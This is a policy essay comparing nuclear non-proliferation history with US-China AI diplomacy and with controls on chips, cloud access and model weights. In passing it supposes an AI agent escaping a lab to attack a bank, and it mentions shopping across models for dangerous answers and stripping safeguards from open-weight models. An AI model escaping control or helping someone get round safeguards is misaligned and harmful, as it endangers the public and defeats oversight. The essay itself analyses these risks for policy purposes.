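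Five countries have built the bomb since the treaty opened for signature: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. Israel is a borderline case because it was already close to a weapon by then. South Africa dismantled its weapons and admitted to them only in 1993. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed, and all three agreed to return them to Russia, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The number of nuclear-armed states has therefore risen from five in 1968 to nine.

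The gap between 15 or 20 and nine doesn't measure the treaty's effect. The intelligence figure counted countries with a motive, and nobody expected all of them to act on it. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was arguing for a treaty at the time, so it had reason to stress the danger. Scholars also disagree about the cause. Morten Maerli and Sverre Lodgaard think there would be many more nuclear states without the treaty. Etel Solingen credits the regime with some successes but argues that leaders' efforts to stay in power at home may have mattered more. Coe and Vaynman's model supports crediting the regime. American defence guarantees also helped limit the spread. The treaty probably slowed it, but nobody can say by how much.

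The sponsors' own arsenals are easier to count. The table's first two columns come from *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, and the third comes from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running estimate that now extends to the start of 2026. All three columns exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| Country | 1965 | 1975 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31,139 | 27,519 | 3,700 |
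| Soviet Union / Russia | 6,144 | 19,235 | 4,400 |
| Britain | 271 | 500 | 225 |
| France | 32 | 188 | 290 |
| China | 5 | 180 | 620 |
| Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea | 0 | 20 | 510 |
| Total | 37,591 | 47,642 | 9,745 |

The world probably had about 40,000 warheads when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, judging by the figures for 1965 and 1975. The American stockpile had already peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013). The Soviet Union did most of the later building, and its stockpile grew roughly sixfold between 1965 and 1985. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and has since fallen 83%, to 12,187 on a comparable count that includes retired warheads.

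Article VI deserves little credit for that fall. The total rose for the first eighteen years after the superpowers promised to negotiate, and most of the cuts came in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. The number of usable warheads is now rising again. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that it increased by about 130 during 2025, partly because they reassessed Russia's forces. The overall total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads.

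The five exempt powers hold about 95% of the world's usable warheads, while inspectors spend nearly all their time in countries that have none. That is a sensible way to look for new nuclear states, but it does nothing about the danger of war between the existing ones.

### Whom the sponsors let off

Both superpowers excused friends, but Washington also sometimes concealed what it knew. It usually had better intelligence on other countries' nuclear work than the agency did. Declassified American records cover thirteen cases in which Washington had private evidence that a nuclear programme broke the rules or, for states outside the treaty, the wider norm. In eight, officials shared the evidence with other governments or leaked it to the press. In the other five (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990), they kept it to themselves.

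Whether American officials publicised or concealed a country's nuclear programme depended mostly on whether Washington could make the country stop and whether other countries would follow if they found out. Officials publicised South Korea's programme in 1975, through suppliers and the newspapers, because Seoul relied on American troops and on $225 million a year in military aid. South Korea suspended the programme the next year. Officials expected Brazil to ignore them, but they publicised its programme too because they thought its neighbours would stay calm. They concealed a programme when they expected pressure to fail and feared that others would copy it.

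The reasoning is clearest in the case of Israel. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a weapon. Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, argued that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", because Egypt or Syria might then seek a Soviet nuclear guarantee and wavering governments elsewhere might refuse to join the new treaty. When Prime Minister Golda Meir visited in September 1969, the two governments agreed that Israel would not test or announce its weapons, and Nixon probably promised in return to stop pressing it to give them up.

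Concealing one state's bomb can keep a neighbour from building its own, because a suspicion is less alarming than a certainty. Suppose the neighbour will build a bomb once it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that its rival has one. If it puts the chance at 40%, it waits, but an official announcement would raise its estimate above 60%. If the neighbour learns that Washington hides such cases, however, American silence no longer reassures it, and it may come to suspect a bomb where there is none. An agency with its own inspectors would be harder to silence, but it might also announce violations that nobody could reverse.

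The same evidence does not settle how often Washington was unable to stop a programme. The records show what officials believed, and officials who did not want to confront a friendly government had a motive to believe that they would fail. Kissinger wrote that the United States could not control Israel's programme and "may not want to try to". Favouritism toward allies helps to explain Pakistan, but not the whole pattern, since India and Iraq were not American allies.

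Washington needed Pakistan as a base for arming the Afghan resistance to the Soviet army. A 1985 law barred most American aid unless the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this every year through 1989, when the Soviet army left Afghanistan. In 1990 Bush declined to certify it, and the aid stopped. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After Khan confessed in 2004, when Washington again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, Pakistan's president pardoned him and the United States did not punish the government.

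India received a formal exception. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to India's first nuclear test, agreed in 2008 to let its members sell to India, and the US Congress approved a civilian nuclear agreement with India the same year. India thus got much of the help that other countries had forgone nuclear weapons to get, without joining the treaty or giving up its own weapons.

North Korea had no such protection from the United States, which publicised its nuclear programme and pressed for sanctions. China began calling for sanctions relief in 2018, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

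The sponsors of an AI regime would probably be tempted to hide violations in the same way, because their intelligence services would know more than any new agency. If they discovered that a middle-sized country had secretly trained a model that could design pathogens, and they could not make it stop, they might prefer that its neighbours never found out.

### The charge of discrimination

Governments could see that the regime was unfair before they signed. In 1967 France said the draft treaty "settles nothing", even though it would recognise France as a nuclear power. The French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, complained that countries with nuclear weapons could go on making them, while the treaty forbade other countries to make them, though most could not have done so anyway. He saw no disarmament in it, only "a strengthening of the monopolies of the great powers". A second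 article in New Left Review quotes his remarks at length. China took a similar view.

India objected partly on principle. Its delegate at the Geneva talks, V.C. Trivedi, called the inspections a new form of economic colonialism. The draft also banned other countries from making nuclear explosives for peaceful uses such as excavation, and the United States offered to supply the explosives commercially instead. Indian representatives called this "atomic apartheid".

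But India also had a security problem because it bordered a hostile nuclear power. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told American officials that she saw no alternative to keeping the nuclear option open. Her government sent an envoy, L.K. Jha, to Moscow, London and Washington to ask for protection against nuclear attack. The superpowers offered guarantees only to states that signed the treaty, and they put those guarantees in a separate, weakly binding Security Council resolution.

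The Indian journalist Girilal Jain thought the exemption was the treaty's purpose. In his May 1968 article *Russo-American Duopoly*, he argued that the treaty would keep new countries from getting nuclear weapons, while the superpowers would constantly improve their own weapons and make the race too expensive for Britain, France and China. The first half of this prediction has held up better than the second. China's stockpile has grown from 5 warheads to 620 and is now growing faster than any other country's.

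Allies complained too. Italian officials resented their "second-class status", Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty, and Australia's prime minister did not want to give up the nuclear option for 25 years without knowing what would happen in Asia. The UN General Assembly still endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. France, India and Brazil abstained, according to the roll call the IAEA printed with the treaty's text. According to IDSA, many governments that voted in favour also considered the treaty lopsided but preferred it to no treaty.

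The superpowers made two arguments in their defence. The first was that each extra nuclear state makes a nuclear war more likely, whatever the existing ones do. Even Couve de Murville conceded that there would be "great danger" in more and more countries making the weapons. Few strategists have disputed this, though Kenneth Waltz argued that the bomb makes its owners more cautious. The second was that tying the treaty to disarmament would block both. Given how slowly the superpowers later negotiated over their own arsenals, they were probably right that a treaty with binding cuts would not have passed in 1968.

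Critics replied that the sponsors should have compared their treaty with the one India wanted, which would have stopped all proliferation, including the growth of existing arsenals. In the critics' view, refusing to sign such a treaty was the superpowers' choice. The unequal treaty was still worth having for a country that feared its neighbour more than it feared the superpowers, but it mostly protected China, the rival India feared. The argument that an unequal treaty is better than none is therefore weakest for a country that fears one of the sponsors.

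Most of the objectors eventually joined the treaty, including all four countries that had voted against it and most of those that had abstained. France and China announced in 1991 that they would join. New Left Review attributes France's reversal to the end of the Soviet Union and the Gulf War, which drew Paris closer to Washington, and China's to its isolation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Both also gave up little by joining, since the treaty let them keep their weapons. India never joined, and in 1998 it tested again and declared itself a nuclear power. This made its objection to dividing the world into nuclear haves and have-nots harder to take at face value, although the treaty was still as unequal as before.

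### Cooperation in 2026

Members review the treaty about every five years. In 1985, when arsenals were near their peak and Israel had recently bombed an inspected reactor in Iraq, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to get an agreed text. The review conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without one.

Iran was the main obstacle to consensus. According to diplomats interviewed for the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted that the text criticise Iran's nuclear programme. Iran refused, and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, decided that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward. He then sought agreement on at least improving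 the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too. Russia also pressed to delete a passage on North Korea's weapons, over South Korea's objections.

The nuclear powers did cooperate to weaken the draft's wording on disarmament. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), all five pushed to remove language calling on them to begin disarmament talks, or even to discuss them urgently, and they cut milder requests for openness about their arsenals. Campaigners quoted by InDepthNews thought the draft read as though the nuclear-armed states had written it. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals had expired in February.

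This is a bad sign for the theory of sponsor cooperation. In the Cold War regime, the exempt powers agreed both on their exemption and on restraining outsiders, which was supposed to justify it. They now agree only on the exemption. The superpowers were rivals in 1985 too, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the change. Outsiders have become useful to Russia and China. Russia has relied on Iran and North Korea for weapons to use in Ukraine, and China's imports of Iranian oil have more than doubled since 2020, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*.

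The United States also helped wreck the arrangement. Russia had been a leading partner in the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which gave Russia and China less reason to trust its next offer. Iran's experience weakens the case for membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since Iran was a member under inspection when it was bombed, although the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had found it in breach of its duties.

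The Quincy Institute argues that all three powers would still gain from working together, because a wave of new nuclear states would include American allies close to Russia and China. That is plausible, since a nuclear-armed Japan or South Korea would alarm Beijing. But the powers had the same interest while cooperation was breaking down, and it did not stop Russia from shielding North Korea. *The fault lines that persist* (Khotcholava, November 2026) found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The next review conference is due in 2031.

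## What the United States and China have agreed on AI misuse by others

The United States and China have so far issued only short statements on AI, usually a sentence or two in a longer announcement about trade. Since November 2024 they have affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, opened a dialogue about AI risks and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The clearest promise to restrain AI misuse by others came from one American official in May 2026, and China's confirmation was much vaguer.

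### From Geneva to Beijing

The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and that the conversation drifted to politics and trade. Zheng also blames the political transition in Washington and differing views of the threat.

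Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander stress that each side had its own reasons for the policy and did not make its restraint depend on the other's. The diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. Zheng calls the statement largely symbolic, but also takes it as evidence that rivals can agree about risks that neither can accept. Neither government offered a way to check it, and one would be hard to design, because an inspector could confirm that an officer had to approve a launch but not whether the officer would ever question the software's advice.

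MacCarthy and Schonander trace the return to talks to 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and would not be released publicly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. Trump visited Beijing five weeks after the announcement. Afterwards his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, a much weaker commitment than the protocol Bessent described.

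Bessent's protocol is the closest either government has come to proposing a condominium, in which China would help write the rules. The protocol would restrain non-state actors and leave both powers free to develop what they liked. But Bessent also described the rules as American. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* quotes him as saying that Washington would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world".

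### The September dialogue and the incident channel

In September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, and Trump and Xi accepted the idea.

The two governments announced the result in slightly different words. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and sets the next exchange for "by November 2026". The Chinese version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints alongside it, uses "AI" and sets the exchange for "in November 2026". In both versions, the governments promise a channel for incidents. They had already held one session by then, which China's commerce ministry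 called a "first dialogue" on AI, during that month's trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

The dialogue does not restrain anyone, because its stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. The channel could do more, but its terms are vague. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

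Either government might hesitate to warn the other about an AI incident. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory and breaks into an American bank. An early warning would help both countries contain the damage, but Beijing would have to admit fault and reveal what the agent could do. It might prefer to wait and hope that nobody traced the attack. Washington might do the same if an American laboratory were at fault. Neither government has announced a penalty for failing to warn the other.

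The September documents refer to other states and non-state actors only by implication. According to the Chinese account of the talks, the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", a phrase that could cover terrorists, companies or governments. Three days after the visit, a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance. Guo replied that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A US-Chinese condominium would take that role from the United Nations.

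### Shenzhen, and the meeting promised for November

On 10 November, before leaving for the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to the Straits Times report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The report also notes that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails, for fear of losing the American lead.

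Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). But the two reportedly agreed that some joint guardrails were needed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreed guardrails. It reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks, and an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

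AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described a more specific agreement to CNBC the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he put it more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses a single target, but the second probably would not. Xinhua's account mentions neither version, so the evidence for the commitment is Bessent's word.

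It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. On 8 October a reporter asked when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, and the Chinese foreign ministry referred the question to the responsible department, according to the news site Wallstreetcn's *When will the first meeting of the US-China AI dialogue take place?* (2026). Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session, and there seems to be no public record of one by early December. Bessent had said beforehand that the presidents' meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so the dialogue may have consisted only of their conversation. Neither government has published a result from any separate session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

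### Confidence-building or condominium

The table sets out what each step amounts to.

| Step | Whom it restrains | Binding? | How anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024: human control of nuclear decisions | Both powers | No | No agreed method |
| May 2026: protocol on non-state actors | Non-state actors, if the two powers ever write it | No; Beijing confirmed only a dialogue | No agreed method |
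| September 2026: AI dialogue | Nobody | No | By whether it meets |
| September 2026: incident channel | Nobody; each power would warn the other | No known duty to warn | A power would have to discover an unreported incident itself |
| November 2026: joint guardrails | Unclear | No | Nothing specific to check |
| November 2026: humans in military decisions | Both powers' armed forces | No; Bessent announced it in an interview | No agreed method |

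One could argue that this is already an early form of condominium. The two strongest AI powers are discussing risks that concern everybody, other countries have no part in the talks, and neither power has accepted a limit on its own development. The nuclear regime also began with private understandings, long before the superpowers had a treaty.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, instead classes the September measures as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and so reduce the danger of accidental escalation. In Lonergan's reading, they are not arms control because they would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and they have no enforcement or verification. Bessent described much the same purpose when he spoke of moving "from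 opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

Lonergan's reading fits the evidence better because the United States and China aren't jointly restraining anyone else. They have not drawn up a list of dangerous capabilities that outsiders may not have, or agreed to act together against a country that acquires one. Their failure to restrain themselves is no objection to calling the arrangement a condominium, because a condominium exempts its sponsors by design. The two powers' most specific statements, on nuclear weapons and on military decisions, are about their own conduct. In terms of the five sources of catastrophe, these statements address conflict between sponsors much more than non-state misuse.

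The controls that do exist mostly work against joint oversight by the two powers. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. In June, Washington had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two best models, and in mid-July it still limited the stronger one, Mythos 5, to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. On the day of the new chip limits, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, and its spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" small circles in AI (Zeng 2026, *Foreign ministry: the two sides remain in contact about the leaders' meeting*). China had formed its own AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to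 Asia Times. The two powers are competing for third countries, as Moscow and Washington did in the 1950s, before they agreed to stop arming their clients.

Washington and Beijing might be colluding in private, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, and their public statements would not show it. But a secret understanding about AI would still have to affect how the two governments treat outsiders, and so far there is no sign of joint pressure on anyone.

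### The Brookings and Tsinghua agenda

The most detailed plan for joint action against non-state actors comes from the unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua run. Chan makes three proposals.

The first is a common set of safeguards for models that the public can use, limiting what they will produce on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Without one, an attacker can try models from both countries until one gives the dangerous answer, a tactic called "safety arbitrage". Refusals by one country's models achieve very little if a model from the other country will help design a pathogen, so common rules would be more useful than strict rules in one country.

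This works well for models that a company runs on its own servers, but much less well for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model without the developer knowing. MacCarthy and Schonander call securing such models an unsolved technical problem and point out that almost all Chinese models are open.

The second proposal is to share data on people who try to misuse AI, including their prompts, the answers they got, their patterns of behaviour and perhaps their identities. This could help when two companies each see a harmless-looking half of the same plot. The closest existing model is cooperation against drugs. The two countries' police recently worked together on cases involving new psychoactive substances and arrested dozens of suspects, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Sharing AI data would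 be more delicate, because prompts that nearly succeeded would also help the recipient break the sender's models. Washington would also worry about giving Beijing the names of people whom Beijing calls criminals but Washington regards as dissidents. Lonergan notes that China treats AI as a risk to party security as well as to international security, which makes this worry more serious.

The third proposal is a hotline. Chan's example is a group that attacks one country and disguises the attack as the work of the other. A call from Beijing denying responsibility would prove little on its own, since Beijing would deny it whether or not it was guilty. The denial would be more convincing if Beijing also handed over account records showing who had used the model. A hotline therefore depends on the two sides having some practice at sharing data, yet the two governments have agreed to build the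 hotline first. Bessent's exchange of testing methods is a weak form of the first proposal, and nothing in the official statements matches the second.

The Chinese participants support all this on conditions, and Qi Haotian sets three. First, cooperation should deal with specific dangers, such as AI-enabled intrusions or the misuse of biology, without requiring agreement on political values. Second, it should grow in small, separate steps, beginning with parallel safeguards and limited technical exchanges, so that neither side exposes too much at once. Third, it should not hold back development, at home or in poorer countries, so Qi wants it to target clearly defined dangerous uses and avoid "broad limitations on capability diffusion".

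The third condition matters most for a condominium. Qi and Zheng would accept joint action against terrorists and criminals, but they reject a general denial of the technology to other states. Zheng wants a United Nations framework in which governments agree on each state's duty to prevent misuse at home. Both scholars write in their own names, but Guo's and Mao's remarks are consistent with their position. On this evidence, China might join a campaign against non-state actors but would probably refuse, at least in public, to join one against the AI programs of third states.

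Michael O'Hanlon, another American participant, supports Chan's proposals but doubts that they are enough. Computers and biological laboratories have no large, distinctive physical footprint, so arms control is harder in these fields than it was with nuclear weapons. Governments have never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. O'Hanlon suggests measures such as screening people who order synthetic DNA, but expects them to work only if the major powers stop using advanced technologies against one another.

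### Whether to talk at all

Americans who oppose talks argue that Beijing would use them to slow the United States, which is ahead. A mutual pause would hurt the leader more, because the follower could use the time to catch up. A promise would also constrain the United States more, since journalists, courts and employees would expose an American breach, while few people could expose a Chinese one. Beijing could also make its cooperation on safety depend on access to chips, a worry that gets some support from the Geneva meeting, where the talk turned to trade. Trump is reluctant about guardrails because he too fears losing the lead, and Bessent argues that keeping it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using.

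Chinese state media and commentators are similarly suspicious. Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that they maintained Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected more American controls to follow. Bessent had said in May that there would probably be no talks if China were leading. Each side thus tends to see the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness. Some American proposals also give the Chinese some basis for suspicion. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", though he would accept modest constraints on American capabilities too.

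MacCarthy and Schonander respond to both fears by proposing narrower talks. Technical experts from the two governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models for specific dangers, without either side trading anything. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. Under this approach, each government adopts the safeguards it wants, whatever the other does. The talks would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China's open-model policy. McGuire also wants chip controls kept out, and argues that tightening them would not rule out cooperation on safety. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes for more, including agreed red lines on cyber operations and biosecurity, but MacCarthy and Schonander think this is unrealistic for now.

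The fear that either side will trick the other has a good answer, because the agreements so far require no concessions that a government could lose. The objection about slowing the leader doesn't apply to these agreements either, since none of them limits training or release. Talks could still do harm indirectly if officials came to treat the meetings as a substitute for protecting their own systems, but that is an argument for continuing the talks and protecting those systems as well.

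Parallel action is weak because it covers only the measures a government would take anyway. In the game between two sponsors, either would act alone when stopping an outsider required little sacrifice, but only a bargain could get them to act when it required more. Blocking requests for pathogen designs probably requires little. Stopping companies from publishing the parameters of dangerous models requires much more, above all from China, which has spread its technology through open models. MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right that pressing Beijing on this now would end the talks. But published parameters are also the easiest way for a non-state actor to get a capable model, so a dialogue that leaves them out cannot deliver what Bessent promised in May. Washington is in a poor position to raise the issue because it decided in July 2025 to encourage open models of its own.

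## How dangerous AI could be kept from other states and private groups

An outsider can get dangerous AI by training a model, by stealing or downloading one that somebody else trained, or by using one through the company that hosts it. A regime would need controls on each of these routes. For some weapons, it could also control the physical materials needed to make them. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, has the fullest plan, which is to track chips, guard the parameters of the best models and screen the people who use them. A condominium would have to use the same tools on outsiders much richer than the rogue actors that plan was meant for.

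### Chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat these chips like enriched uranium and to know at all times where the best ones are. A seller would apply for a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare the number of chips they found with the number declared, much as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. Inspectors would also check that chips an owner had written off were out of use, so nobody could secretly resell them.

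Chips could also report where they are. A chip would exchange signals with several landmarks at known positions, and the delays would show the farthest it could be from each one. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a signal reaches the chip and returns within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres. That would usually identify the country, but it would not distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

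Chips could be designed to shut down in the wrong country. They could also need regular permission to keep working, or connect only to chips on an approved list, which would stop a smuggler from building a large cluster. Most of this takes only new firmware, the software closest to the hardware, because Nvidia's widely used H100 chip already has security features that engineers could adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such features to supplement export controls by reducing the number of working smuggled chips.

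For now the main enforcer is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of American chip technology for the US Commerce Department. An international agency could keep a common register, but chip makers and customs officers would still do most of the work. China would also have to track the chips it makes for itself. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that an American example would encourage this, citing the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure uranium and chemical weapons in Russia after the Soviet collapse. However, China does not need the money as Russia did at the time.

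Smuggling is the most obvious way for chip controls to fail. A company can buy chips legally in one country and send them on to another. Because of this risk, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began in November 2026 to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sale.

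Projects too small to notice are a harder problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s or their equivalent to develop about half of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer trying to push the frontier still needs a lot of chips. Chip controls are therefore much better at stopping a state from building its own frontier program than at stopping a small group from adapting an existing model.

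To find small projects, an agency would need the methods of police and intelligence services. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, written for a stricter agreement that would halt frontier research everywhere. They include sting operations, rewards for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The American securities regulator has paid whistleblowers over $2 billion since 2010, which is a good precedent for rewards. The precedent for inspections is weaker. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no government has ever used this power.

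### Rented computing power

An outsider does not need to own chips, because cloud companies rent them by the hour. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Chinese companies used such rentals to get around American limits on chip sales. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of selling them remote access to American chips. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to stop such arrangements in third countries.

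The rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that American export rules use. An H100 scores about 4,700, so the limit is roughly 2,500 of them. Data centres that share work count as one. Those already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports, according to Morrison Foerster. The threat is strong because a data centre that cannot buy new chips soon falls behind.

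An agency guarding against every outsider would need a broader rule. Cloud companies everywhere would have to identify their customers and report large training runs, and the agency would have to combine the reports to catch anyone who split a job between providers. Each government would enforce the rule on data centres in its territory, and the sponsors would threaten to withhold chips from governments that did not.

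The American rule shows how such a system could fail. It depends on what the exporter knows, so a front company headquartered elsewhere could hide the real customer. A group renting a few dozen chips would also fall far below the threshold, which officials set with Chinese companies in mind. This focus on China is also a political obstacle to a condominium, since Washington would have to run the controls jointly with the country it designed them to hold back.

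### How much delay higher costs buy

Controls on chips and cloud computing mostly make dangerous AI more expensive for outsiders. Suppose that reproducing some capability costs $C$ today, and that the cost falls $r$-fold each year as chips and methods improve. After $t$ years it costs $C/r^t$. A group with a hundredth of the necessary budget can afford it when $r^t = 100$, so it has to wait

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln r}$$

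years. Controls that multiply the cost by $k$ add $\ln k/\ln r$ years to the wait, whatever the group's budget.

| Yearly fall in cost ($r$) | Wait with 1/100 of the budget | Extra wait if controls raise the cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 70-fold | 1.1 years | 0.5 years |

A threefold fall is about what researchers measured for better training methods alone in the decade to 2023. The last row is an estimate from more recent events. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Yet *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that in October 2026 a model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, did as well on hacking tests as the best closed models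 had done six or seven months earlier. If falling costs alone explained how Zhipu caught up, the cost would have to fall 50- to 100-fold a year.

This estimate is crude because Anthropic's spending includes serving its customers, and because a follower can copy methods that the leader had to discover. But an outsider could copy them too, so the more useful reading is that spending a tenth as much put a skilled company about half a year behind. Controls that raised the company's costs tenfold might cause a similar delay. A terrorist group without Zhipu's engineers would take much longer to train such a model, if it could do so at all.

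The exemption also affects $r$. Barnett and Scher's Halt would restrict research as well as chips, and Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. The sponsors of a condominium would continue their research, and every method they published or leaked would make it cheaper for everyone else to reach the same capability.

### Stolen and published weights

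This arithmetic applies only to an outsider who has to train a model. Someone who gets hold of a finished model's weights (its parameters) does not have to train one. In July 2026 Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte per parameter, the model fits on a portable hard drive and in the memory of 35 H100s, about one-seventieth of the American threshold for cloud computing.

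Let $L$ be the lag between the first time a frontier model has a capability and the first time outsiders can get the weights of a model that has it too. If an outsider's budget is $B$ and it can afford to run the model, its wait is whichever is shorter:

$$T = \min\left(\frac{\ln (C/B)}{\ln r},\; L\right).$$

If $r$ were 3, a group with a hundredth of the budget would wait 4.2 years if it had to train the model itself. If $L$ is six months, it waits only six months, and chip controls that would have delayed its own training by two years would not make it wait any longer. The regime can then delay this group only by increasing $L$. Chip controls still help if they slow down the companies that publish weights, but everyone else's access depends mainly on who releases a model and who steals one.

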